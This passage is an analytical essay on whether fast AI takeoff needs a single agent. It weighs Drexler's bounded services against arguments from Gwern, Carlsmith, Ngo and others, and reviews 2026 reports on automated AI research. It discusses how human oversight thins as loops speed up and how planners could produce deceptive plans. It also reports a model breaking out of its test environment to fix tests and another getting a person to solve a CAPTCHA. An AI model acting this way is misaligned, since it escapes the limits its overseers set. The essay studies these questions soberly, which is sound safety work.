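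The proposal shows that a system can work out the best action without any drive to carry it out. Its weak point is the assumption that calculation can be separated from action. Karnofsky supports this assumption by pointing to existing software and to an intuition about intelligence that he says he isn't highly confident in. Google Maps can finish its calculation before anyone starts the car, but research rarely works like that. To find the best training method, a system has to run experiments, look at the results and choose the next experiment, so the calculation itself involves a good deal of action. Karnofsky would let a tool take a few simple, safe actions to collect data, and would give it more freedom as people learn which steps no longer need checking. This seems sensible, but each step that people stop checking makes the tool a little more like an agent with a bounded task.

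Having a person check every step takes time. Suppose a research project involves 1,000 decisions and a person needs ten minutes to approve each one. The approvals alone take 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, no matter how fast the AI is. Hiring more reviewers would only partly help, because many of the decisions depend on earlier ones. Tool AI in its pure form might therefore be too slow for the fastest takeoffs. Drexler's services avoid this delay because they are allowed to act within limits.

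### Research as a collection of tasks

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes AI development as a set of loosely coupled tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Somebody who builds a benchmark doesn't need to know how to lay out a chip, and no task requires competence at everything. AI can therefore take over the tasks one at a time, and each task it takes over can speed up work on the others.

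He argues that AI research could be fully automated. Suppose that advances in AI will let people automate every human task bit by bit. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, so people will be able to automate those too. The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the opening supposition. The argument also doesn't establish what form the AI would take, because a single agent that took over every task would fit it equally well. The case for services depends on several further arguments.

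Learning and performing can be separated. People call a child intelligent because she can learn, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. Drexler imagines an expert whom a drug prevents from forming new long-term memories. We would still recognise the expert's intelligence from brilliant solutions to problems. AI developers routinely create this condition when they train a model, freeze it and release copies that don't change with use. Learning can happen elsewhere, as when a central training process collects the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars and sends improved software back to all of them.

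Separating learning from performing matters because in Yudkowsky's default story, the AI's values drift as it changes itself. A model with frozen weights doesn't change itself in that way. But it can still keep notes in a file and read them the next day, so frozen weights don't guarantee constant behaviour, and developers would also have to control what the system remembers between tasks. Drexler includes that among the available controls. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a longtime reader of his work calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism one of its cornerstones. Separating learning from performing is a good example of that rejection, since we expect the two to go together largely because they do in people.

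Drexler also argues that adding a capability means building a system that has it, which doesn't require changing the system that builds it. A program that develops translators doesn't have to translate, and the translators it produces don't need to be able to develop AI. He therefore treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, which belongs to a collection of development services. If a client wants a system that designs aircraft engines and none exists, the services build one.

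The builder is a product of research, so better research yields better builders, which speed up research. This is recursive improvement, but there is no "self" that improves. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in his model is meant to cover everything that "general" covers in "artificial general intelligence". The two terms are therefore equal in scope by definition, but that doesn't establish that services would be as fast or as cheap as an agent.

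Drexler then asks what would happen if somebody did invent a way to make a self-improving agent. In the usual story, the agent becomes good at AI development before it becomes good at seizing power. Its inventors could therefore use it to speed up their ordinary research before it became dangerous. They could also build it into a sealed, autonomous agent, but Drexler sees no compelling reason to do so.

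This argument depends on a gap between the two abilities that is long enough for people to use. The gap could last years in a slow takeoff but might last weeks in a fast one. There may be no gap at all if the system learns from a broad body of human writing, which contains both machine-learning papers and accounts of how people have manipulated one another. Even with a long gap, the argument shows only that developers *could* use the technology for services, not that they would.

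Drexler's argument from complexity, if it works, does more to link services with speed. Whatever happens inside a self-improving agent has to include everything that happens in AI research, such as proposing ideas, testing them and training models. Drawing a boundary around all this and calling it one machine doesn't make it simpler. It adds the requirements that everything fit inside a single autonomous system and that the system's goals motivate all the useful tasks and none of the harmful ones. Drexler concludes that self-transforming agents would be strictly harder to build, and so don't lie on the shortest path to an intelligence explosion. On this view, developers in a hurry would choose services. (Others reply that integrated agents would outperform services once built, but that is a different question from which comes first.)

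### One turn of the loop

Drexler's list of development tasks includes suggesting implementations, building and testing systems, monitoring them in use and upgrading them. The table combines tasks like these into one improvement cycle, with made-up but plausible limits.

| Stage | Component | What it delivers | Its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a training method | A model that reads the log of past experiments | Twenty ranked proposals | Two hours of computing; no power to start a training run |
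| Testing the proposals | A program that runs small experiments, and a separate model that looks for mistakes in them | A score and a list of doubts for each proposal | A fixed set of chips for three days; no internet access |
| Training a model | A program that applies the winning method | One file of weights | A fixed amount of data and computing; it stops after the last training step |
| Releasing the model | A testing service, and people who read its report | A report, then a decision | A fixed set of tests; no power to alter or approve the model |

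If the people approve the new model, it replaces the old one in the first row, and the next cycle begins with a better source of proposals. AI has then improved AI without any component changing itself. If the old model's goal was limited to its task, it had no reason to resist being replaced, because the task ended when it delivered the twenty proposals.

The cycle continues after each component stops, because something starts the next round and the instruction "keep improving the model" has no natural end. In Drexler's version, people set the objectives, so this instruction comes from the company, and the software that starts each round is little more than a timer. If the company instead let a model decide what to improve next, how many chips to use and when to stop, the limits in the last column would still exist, but an AI system would set them. It is harder to say whether a collection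 managed this way counts as one agent.

The limits in the training row apply to the training program, not to the model it produces. A program that stops on schedule could still produce a model with open-ended goals if the winning method instils them. Drexler accepts that services could be used to build dangerous agents, and that troublesome ones might also arise by accident, but he claims that such agents would be products of AI development rather than what drives it. So the cycle can run without an agent but might still produce one, and the tests in the last row would have to detect it.

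### Where the people go

A loop with people in it can go only as fast as they do. Drexler responds by distinguishing three kinds of human involvement. *Participation* means doing one of the steps, which may delay the loop. *Guidance* means setting objectives and judging results. *Monitoring* means watching information flows, resource use, the abilities of new components and the like, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous. He argues that guidance and monitoring can both happen outside the loop, so they need not slow it down.

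Suppose, for example, that the machine work in one cycle takes 20 days and the human review takes one. Review is then about 5% of the total. If the machine work becomes ten times faster, it takes two days, and review is a third of the total. If it becomes ten times faster again, it takes about five hours, and the company spends most of each cycle waiting for the reviewers. Running ten cycles in a row and reviewing the results once would then take three days rather than twelve.

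However, monitoring outside the loop adds no delay only if people are willing to let the loop continue before they understand its earlier changes. The reviewers now have ten generations of changes to understand in one day, and models that nobody had reviewed proposed the methods behind nine of them. If something went wrong in the second cycle, eight more cycles have been built on it. The reviewers can still reject the whole batch, but they have to notice the problem first.

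Drexler would probably reply that this loop is relatively harmless. He distinguishes basic research, which produces things like algorithms and training methods, from developing applications that do things in the world. A new training method doesn't directly affect anyone outside the laboratory. The risks come mainly from applications, and developers have to ask people what they want from those anyway.

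The distinction is useful, but it's less clear in the cycle above than in his description. The new model starts proposing the next round of research on the day it arrives, which is already an application. A company also has to create and maintain the isolation of the research. Experiments run on real computers, and if the barriers around those computers are weak, basic research can have effects outside the laboratory too.

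### A forecast and a piece of advice

Drexler presents the services model as both a description of AI development and a recommendation for it. According to the model, AI companies already produce services such as translation and face recognition and use AI services in their own research, and this pattern can continue up to superintelligent levels of ability. Drexler recommends that developers keep to the pattern because it makes AI safer. He considers it fortunate that his recommendation matches what developers already do, since they are more likely to follow safety advice that doesn't slow them down.

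If companies turned mainly to integrated agents, the forecast would be wrong, but the advice might become more important. Advice is also useful only if people might otherwise act differently, and Drexler thinks they might. He writes that because so many people want to create AGI, somebody is likely to build it unless others actively prevent it. He also says that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

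Drexler's forecast is therefore mostly about the order of events. Very capable services come first, or readily could, and agents branch off later, in a world that already has powerful AI to help keep them in check. This conflicts with the argument for a single agent, which requires the agent to exist during the fast phase, while everyone else is still weak. The eventual appearance of dangerous agents wouldn't by itself refute Drexler, but it would count against him if an agent had produced most of the progress up to that point.

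The evidence he had in 2019 couldn't settle this. His examples of automated AI research included programs that searched for better network designs, but people still had to define the search space. Someone who expects a self-improving agent would also expect limited AI tools to help human researchers for a time. The two views differ on what happens when the tools can do nearly all of the research.

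### What language models changed

In 2019, Drexler expected broad ability to come from many specialised systems working together. Language models then put a wide range of abilities into a single set of weights. Reviewing his report in 2023, he thought the overall model had held up quite well, but he conceded that language models significantly weakened the argument from complexity, though not decisively. He also said that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

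He had a reasonable answer to part of the problem: general ability can serve a narrow role. Companies fit a general model to a particular job with further training or written instructions. In the cycle above, one language model could propose the methods, look for mistakes in the experiments and run the final tests, with different instructions each time. The limits in the last column would still apply, since being very knowledgeable would not give a model more than its two hours or the power to start a training run. Training and use would also remain separate.

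The claim that an agent would be much harder to build has held up less well. If one model can already do every job in the cycle, turning it into a system that runs the whole cycle might take little more than a standing instruction and access to the chips. Making the system reliable over long stretches of work would still be a real obstacle, but developers would not have to invent a machine that contains everything. The checks also get weaker, because a model reviewing proposals from a copy of itself may well miss the same mistakes. After 2023, then, the case for services depends less on what is technically easiest and more on what developers choose to do.

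Drexler has continued to argue that specialisation will prevail. In the subtitle of a June 2025 post on his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he claims that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* similarly describes how a language model can act as the general interface that understands a request and finds the right tools for it, while other systems do much of the work. Because coordinating tools is itself a task, he thinks it doesn't matter how general any one tool is.

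The essay's best example, which predates language models, is software that automatically computes gradients, the formulas that show how to adjust a neural network's weights. Researchers once had to work these out by hand for each new family of networks, which was slow and error-prone. Software such as Theano automated the work and opened deep learning to far more people. Drexler credits this advance, together with large datasets and graphics chips, with setting off the deep learning revolution.

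Theano, a tool with no goals, greatly sped up AI research, but people still supplied everything else the research needed. Drexler acknowledges that this kind of feedback still passes through people, and says that relieving one bottleneck brings only incremental gains, while breaking all of them would bring a revolution. Theano is much better evidence for the early, incremental part of his account than for the revolution.

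Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same growing list of delegated tasks as Drexler. The company says it delegates an increasing share of AI development to AI systems. It thinks that this trend, taken far enough and with enough computing power, leads to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, though it adds that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. Anthropic, too, describes the endpoint as *an* AI system, but the single-agent argument depends on whether one system ends up doing the whole job, including deciding what the successor should be like.

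By around the end of 2025, Drexler was putting less weight on forecasts. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he grants that people may develop unified agents and presents his work as an analysis of options: "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options." He still thinks the industry has moved toward his view, because systems with many components have become dominant and products sold as "agentic" mostly organise work on particular tasks.

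He recommends organising AI the way people organise large projects. Planners propose alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, separate units carry out limited jobs on fixed budgets, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change. Nobody involved understands the whole project, yet spacecraft built this way have reached the Moon. AI systems could compete to draft and criticise the plans while people make the choices. The comparison is good evidence that limited roles can together produce an extraordinary result, but weaker evidence about speed, since those projects took years and had people in every role. If AI filled most of the roles, the people choosing among the plans could become the bottleneck, as in Karnofsky's proposal, though they would have far fewer decisions to make.

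### Many minds without limits

Some writers reject the idea of a single machine without accepting limits like Drexler's. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea that a single mind will bootstrap itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". The three, who all have positions at Google, expect the next intelligence explosion to be plural and social, with billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents working in shifting combinations.

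Part of their evidence comes from the long series of intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. Evans and his co-workers had found that in two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, these steps often read like an argument among several people who question and correct one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and rewarding a model only for accuracy was enough to make the style more common. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the style, and they report that it is one cause of the models' higher accuracy on hard problems.

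This result is only weak evidence against a takeoff driven by a single agent, because the debate takes place inside one model working on one question in one process. If good thinking does need several points of view, the experiment suggests that a single model can supply them all. A lone superintelligence could presumably debate with itself in the same way.

Evans and colleagues also argue from history that greater intelligence has repeatedly come from new forms of social organisation, and they expect the next increase to come the same way. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.

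This prediction depends on AI following the earlier pattern, and there is good reason to think it might not. A primate couldn't enlarge its own brain or copy what it knew into another's, so adding individuals and improving how they communicated was almost the only way forward. AI developers can add more systems and improve communication between them, but they can also train a larger model or run an existing one for longer on each problem. Past growth in intelligence may have been social partly because biology left few alternatives.

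A future with many agents is not necessarily bounded. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different subtasks and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can set up its own group. They expect these groups to grow when a problem is complicated and disappear once it is solved. But if the original agent has an open-ended goal, there will always be another problem, and every new group will serve that same goal. The whole system would then be a unified agent, like the paper-clip machine.

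Whatever safety Drexler's components have comes from limits on their time, resources and permissions. Evans and his co-authors rely more on roles and institutions. A courtroom works, they say, because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined positions whoever fills them, and AI agents could have similar positions. Some agents would check others. A labour department's AI, for example, might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias. A role governs what an agent does while filling it but doesn't remove the agent's other goals, so safety depends on how well the institutions work. Evans and his colleagues recognise that these institutions mostly don't exist yet, and they want people to put as much effort into building them as into building the agents. If takeoff were fast, the institutions would have to be built beforehand.

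## Whether integrated agents outcompete tools and services

A fast takeoff could begin with services and still end with an agent, because competition could favour an agent even if fast progress didn't require one. Suppose one company coordinates hundreds of limited services, while its rival hands a whole research programme to a single system and lets it choose every step. If the rival gets better results for the same money, other companies will copy it or fall behind.

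An *integrated agent* is a single system that does a whole job and decides on the intermediate steps itself. Its task may still be bounded, so competition could favour systems that act without asking permission, or systems with no internal divisions, without favouring the open-ended goals that the argument for a single dangerous agent requires.

### A tool with an agent's insides

In a 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky allowed that a planning tool might be the best design but denied that it was obviously safe, because a tool and an agent of equal ability would differ much less in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. A program that did for every problem what Google Maps does for routes would have to work out what the user wanted, predict each plan's results, find a good plan and explain it. Building an agent raises nearly the same problems, and he thought both projects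 would need the same specialists.

Finding the plan is harder than the comparison with Google Maps implies, since no program can check every possible plan. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a given solution. But by his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. To outdo them, a tool would have to do original computer science and write new programs.

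A tool's explanation of its recommendation can also be impossible to check or misleading. When Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommended a pawn move, its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a cancer drug for reasons that nobody can check. Programmers could reward it for plans that users understand and like, but then the best-scoring report might mislead users and steer them toward whatever the program rates highly. Drexler thinks developers can avoid this by having a system lay out several options with their costs, benefits and risks, without rewarding it for getting any of them accepted. But he adds that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

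Karnofsky had expected advanced AI to be a tool partly because ordinary software already works that way. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without showing anyone a suggestion first, because getting human advice would take more effort than it was worth. People mostly notice the small part of software that interacts with them. He seems right that software normally acts without permission, but it doesn't normally have open-ended goals. A program that manages memory isn't designed to do anything beyond that task.

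### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues mainly that competition puts pressure on the people who build and use tool AIs to turn them into agents. In high-frequency trading, for example, if a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As the program improves, keeping the person involved becomes a greater disadvantage.

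In "advanced chess", where people compete with a computer's help, the human role shrank in stages. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players, who no longer had to be grandmasters, mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, more and more victories came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Since then, the human contribution has shrunk mainly to preparing openings before the game.

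AI research may also come to work better without people, though chess is an unusually favourable case for removing them. Chess has an exact score and a fixed set of legal moves, so everyone could see when the human had become a liability. Nobody has such a score for choosing a research programme, so a company might trust its senior researchers long after they had stopped helping, or drop them too early because the AI looked good on what the company could measure.

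Gwern also argues that customers want results and treat advice as a poor substitute. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. The demand for action is real, but most of it is demand for finished jobs. A self-driving car does much more for its passenger than a map does, but its job still ends when it reaches the destination.

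A tool might even recommend that its controller turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool whose task is to find the best plan for some goal using its controller's resources. The paper points out that those resources include the AI itself, which is smart and could improve itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work. The tool doesn't need a hidden goal to recommend this. A careful controller would refuse, but one who is losing to a rival has a reason to accept. The advice may also be correct from the controller's point of view, which makes it harder to resist.

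### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern claims that agents are faster than tools and also more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what it learns from. The claim about intelligence is more ambitious. If agents were only faster, a company in a slow market could do without them.

Suppose a program has to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material melts, and each test shows only whether a sample melted at one temperature. If it tests random temperatures, it would need roughly a thousand tests to get within a degree. If it chooses each temperature based on the last result, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only ten. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the precision rather than with the precision itself.

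Gwern finds opportunities for such choices at every level of machine learning.

| Where the system chooses | What it chooses | What normally ends the choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Within one computation | Which parts of an image to examine closely, and for how long | The answer |
| During training | Which examples to use next, and how much to change the network after each | The end of the training run |
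| In collecting data | Which unlabelled photographs to ask a person about | The budget for labels |
| In designing a network | How many layers to use, and of what kind | The budget for the search |
| In the outside world | Which experiment to run, or which action to try | Whatever limit the developer sets |

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is the most impressive example. It first learned to predict moves from a collection of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, because this let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

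These examples come with a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to take no action except reporting its answer, which makes it a tool. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also doesn't account for the harm from mistakes or the effort of supervision. For example, companies set spending limits for clerks, even though an employee who can sign for every company account can do everything that a clerk with a limit can do.

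Most rows of the table contain nothing like a goal for the wider world. Drexler and Gwern cite some of the same research. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding success, to design neural networks. Gwern counts this as an example of agency making AI better. Drexler cites it to show that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent, since the product was a network design. They agree on the facts and differ largely over what to call an agent. If choosing which photograph to label counts as agency, then competition does select for agency, but Drexler's services can have that kind of agency too.

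Language models have since made Gwern's claim about intelligence look too strong. They got most of their broad knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing any of it. But they also confirm Gwern's worry that a tool might contain a dangerous planning process. Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, proved able to imitate agents after training only on prediction. A system may therefore become knowledgeable with little agency, yet need little further work to act as an agent.

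### Three routes to planning systems

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a more careful case for agents in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He focuses on systems that combine two abilities. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to choose actions that promote an objective. *Strategic awareness* means that the model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

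Carlsmith thinks developers could arrive at such systems by three routes. First, the systems may be useful for the jobs people want done. Second, they may be the cheapest to build with available techniques, even if something else would do the job as well. Third, planning and awareness may be hard to keep out of any sufficiently sophisticated system. He compares the second route to a market for tables. If the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, people will make flammable tables, even though no customer wants a table to be flammable.

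He considers usefulness the strongest reason. Planning helps most in a complicated and unfamiliar setting with little chance for trial and error. Selling a new product, running an experiment and winning a war are like this, as are many of the smaller jobs within them. Planning may even help a system that only makes forecasts, because it still has to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

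Carlsmith acknowledges that such reasoning can fail. People have often assumed that AI would need whatever humans use for a task, and he thinks that assumption has a quite poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of the time had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it before they could drive. He also lists reasons why an automated economy might largely do without strategic planners: many tasks don't seem to require them, specialized systems have advantages, and developers may avoid the risks.

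Carlsmith's argument also leaves out three assumptions of the familiar single-agent story: that the system's objectives are long-term, that it has an objective even when nobody has given it a task, and that it is a single undivided program. A planner made of many parts that don't plan individually would count. So even if his argument from usefulness is entirely right, the systems it describes could still have bounded tasks. An AI that manages a clinical trial would do better if it understood the regulator, the budget and the hospital's politics, but its task would still end with the trial.

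The claim that developers can't keep agency out has more radical supporters. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AIs tend to become more driven as they become more effective, and that engineers can't make them docile just by wishing. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Both systems used means that nobody had authorised, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on limits, but they did so to finish the assigned task. The examples are therefore much better evidence of determination within a task than of a goal that outlasts it.

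### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo was sympathetic to Drexler's forecast that services would replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. But he doubted that services could keep their lead. He argued that a powerful service is hard to make safe on its own, while weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

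#### Work that doesn't divide

Ngo's first example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would divide the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would pass that understanding to one that wrote essays.

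Drexler thinks that engineers build complex systems by combining parts, while questions like this one imagine a system that can already do everything and ask how to divide it. For example, the builders of a self-driving car that can talk to its passengers combine separate components for vision, planning and speech.

Dividing the labour works well for cars but less well for essays, because nobody starts with a list of an essay's parts. A better reply is that one broadly knowledgeable service could read everything and write the essay, since Drexler restricts a service's task but not its knowledge. But that is the powerful service in Ngo's dilemma. Its safety then depends on whether a system that understands so much stays within its assigned task, and dividing the labour no longer helps.

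#### Training the whole system at once

*End-to-end training* adjusts a whole system according to its final results, without people assigning jobs to its parts in advance. Ngo pointed out that it was already beating other approaches on the fairly simple tasks of 2019. He thought the basic reason was that people aren't smart enough to work out the best internal structure. The trained system may well have parts, but not parts that anyone can name. If such parts counted as "services", he said, so would the lobes of the human brain, and the combination would be as unsafe as any other mind.

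Drexler accepts that end-to-end training is powerful but doubts that it makes sense for general ability, because he sees no obvious single measure of success that would train a system to make witty conversation, drive a car and do AI research. He also argues that skills are more robust when they are trained separately. A system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball into traffic, but one trained on children in playgrounds will have many examples of children chasing balls. A driving system that can draw on a separate model of human behaviour is therefore safer than one that has to learn everything from driving.

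Language models are a better answer to Drexler's question than he expected. Predicting the next piece of text is a single measure of success, and it trains a model in conversation, programming and much else at once. The ball-chasing example now partly supports integrated systems, because a model trained on a huge variety of text has learned about playgrounds as well as roads. Drexler's point about transferring knowledge between settings was sound, but one large system can transfer that knowledge itself.

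Ngo had predicted that efficiency would favor unified systems over separate services. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once. If a unified system could also learn new tasks as quickly as people do, its owners wouldn't have to retrain it for each one. He thought such a system would no longer be a service but the kind of AGI that people usually worry about. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a general model can still fill a narrow role, as Drexler pointed out after language models appeared.

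His prediction of how the unified system would arise was less accurate. He noted that many researchers expected superhuman AGI to come from reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, where agents would interact fairly freely with their surroundings, much as people and their ancestors did. Agents trained this way might well have had unbounded habits from the start. Developers instead trained their most general models mainly on text and added reinforcement learning afterwards.

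#### The overseer

Even if every service is limited, something has to choose among them, combine them for new tasks and notice when a plan is failing. Ngo calls this the overseer. It would need superhuman planning ability and a broad understanding of the world, and developers might have to train it on very long assignments because some plans take that long to carry out. If it developed goals of its own, it would already have powerful services to use.

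Drexler treats coordination as a set of additional services. Consulting users, selecting systems, supplying them with resources and monitoring their work are separate jobs, and each has to finish without using too much time or too many resources. Ngo expected this answer and thought the real disagreement would be over whether an overseer divided in this way could compete with an undivided one.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, suggested a simple division between a "plan maker", which thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and a "plan executor", which looks at a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Both do bounded tasks, and together they could work on almost anything. Shah at first said that the pair wouldn't seek resources or power for their own sake. When another commenter asked what would stop the plan maker from producing a plan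 to cure cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere, Shah conceded the point, because the plan itself would contain the dangerous steps.

He still thought this would be easier to handle, because people could read the plan before anyone carried it out. That advantage lasts only while somebody reads it. A developer in a hurry could have the plan maker write plans in a form suited to machines and send them directly to the executor. Both components would be as bounded as before, but neither limit would apply to the plan, which could run for years.

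#### The chief executive with nothing to add

Ngo expects competition to eventually lead companies to replace even their chief executives with AI. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The separate AIs would then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, and its owners might well give it an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

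But Drexler doesn't think that competition would force it. He separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. A missile defence system or a trading program has to respond faster than any person can, so people will hand over control. Strategy usually allows more time. The United States has planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though it calls for an overwhelming response within minutes. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader could choose among them quickly if necessary. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless somebody more powerful removes them.

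How much this slows a company down depends on how often strategic decisions come up. If a leader takes a day to choose once a month, a rival without a human leader gains almost nothing. But as with the people who review new models, the same delay matters more when the machine work speeds up. If a comparable decision comes up after every day of that work, the company spends half its time waiting. Drexler expects surprises that demand superhumanly fast rethinking of strategy to be rare, especially when leaders have had superb advice beforehand. This is probably true in an ordinary economy, but it is much less certain in a fast takeoff.

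A leader can also stay in place while making few decisions. In a later exchange, Ngo compared the AI adviser to a chief executive and the human, ready to press a stop button, to a board of directors. Boards matter mainly because they can dismiss people. But a board that never overrules its chief executive provides little protection against one with bad aims, and it has good reason not to overrule if the company loses money whenever the board hesitates.

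### Shah's middle position

Shah agreed with parts of both views. He expected structured collections of services to come first, because they work with less data and computing power. As data and computing power grew, he expected a single integrated system to overtake the services at one task after another. He thought this had already happened in computer vision and language and was starting to happen in robotics. People would meanwhile use structured services for harder tasks, until integrated systems caught up on those too. Two years later, he still held this view, at least for AI up to human level and a little beyond.

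He made an exception for unfamiliar situations. An integrated system should do better on tasks like those in its training, but a structured one should cope better when circumstances change. AI research is largely about things nobody has tried before, so services might keep a lasting advantage at the frontier, though perhaps not a large one if the integrated systems have trained on almost everything.

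Shah also separated two questions that Ngo's dilemma tends to combine: whether future systems will be integrated and opaque, and whether such systems will have long-term goals. He disagreed with Drexler on integration but thought it reasonable to predict that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search for long-term plans. He still worried that training might produce a system with an internal goal that nobody intended. Competition between designs doesn't settle that worry, which is about the effects of training.

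### Who does the research in 2026

By mid-2026, AI systems were doing enough work at leading companies to test some of these predictions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a June report in which Anthropic said human code review had become a bottleneck as its model, Claude, wrote more of the code. Gwern's argument predicts this bottleneck, which gives the company a reason to reduce human review.

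Reviewing code is different from deciding what to build, however. The Decoder describes a scenario from the same report in which people still set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on that path. Drexler's model allows people to stop handling individual steps while still choosing the objectives, so a shortage of reviewers isn't evidence against it. It would be evidence against the model if a company replaced its managers because they were too slow at choosing objectives.

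Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, gives more direct evidence about who is in charge. The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People supervise that work, so leading here is closer to running a project for a manager than to running the laboratory. Even so, the change supports Ngo's expectation that AI would take over coordinating roles as well as separate tasks, and it took only six months.

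In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. The tasks are bounded assignments with a client, as Drexler would expect, but general models do them rather than the many specialised systems he had in mind in 2019.

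Both companies are reporting on themselves. Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent test for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the resulting research and rejected it in both cases. Repeating one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

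Two cases can't establish much, but they count somewhat against the view that integration supplies what services lack. The agents had the whole problem and could choose their own steps, yet they still fell short on the research itself. Ngo could fairly reply that services would have done no better, because judgement about a whole project can't be split into separate tasks. If so, neither design could yet do the hardest part of the job, which people were still doing.

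The port of Bun to Rust, in the same month, was a very different task. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and porting it meant rewriting it in another programming language. The job was large but easy to divide, because tests could check the work. A port also starts from a finished program, so nobody has to decide what the new one should do. This is the best case for Drexler's view that well-defined pieces can add up to something big. How far it extends to AI research depends on how much of that research can be checked by tests, and it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

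None of these cases shows competition favouring open-ended goals. As Gwern and Ngo roughly predicted, the companies have moved toward general models, longer assignments and less human involvement in each step, but people still choose what the work is for. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such a system could pick research directions better than the people who now pick them, its owners would face the choice that Ngo describes for the chief executive, and their competitors might already have made that choice.

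## Whether more capable systems have more coherent goals

Competition may favour integrated agents without giving them open-ended goals. But some theorists argue that greater capability itself brings consistent goals. A system with inconsistent goals wastes effort by working against itself, so developers who keep making systems more capable will also remove the inconsistencies, until each system behaves as if it were maximising a single utility function. If they are right, at least the "coherent" part of premise 3 holds for any sufficiently capable system, whatever its developers built it to do.

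### The money pump

A *money pump* is a series of trades that is certain to leave someone worse off, even though they wanted to make each trade. The philosopher Adam Bales gives an example in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Suppose a system prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana. It pays another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again but is three pence poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so a trader can repeat the cycle and keep taking its money.

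These preferences break one of the four conditions in a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

| Condition | What it requires | A way to break it |
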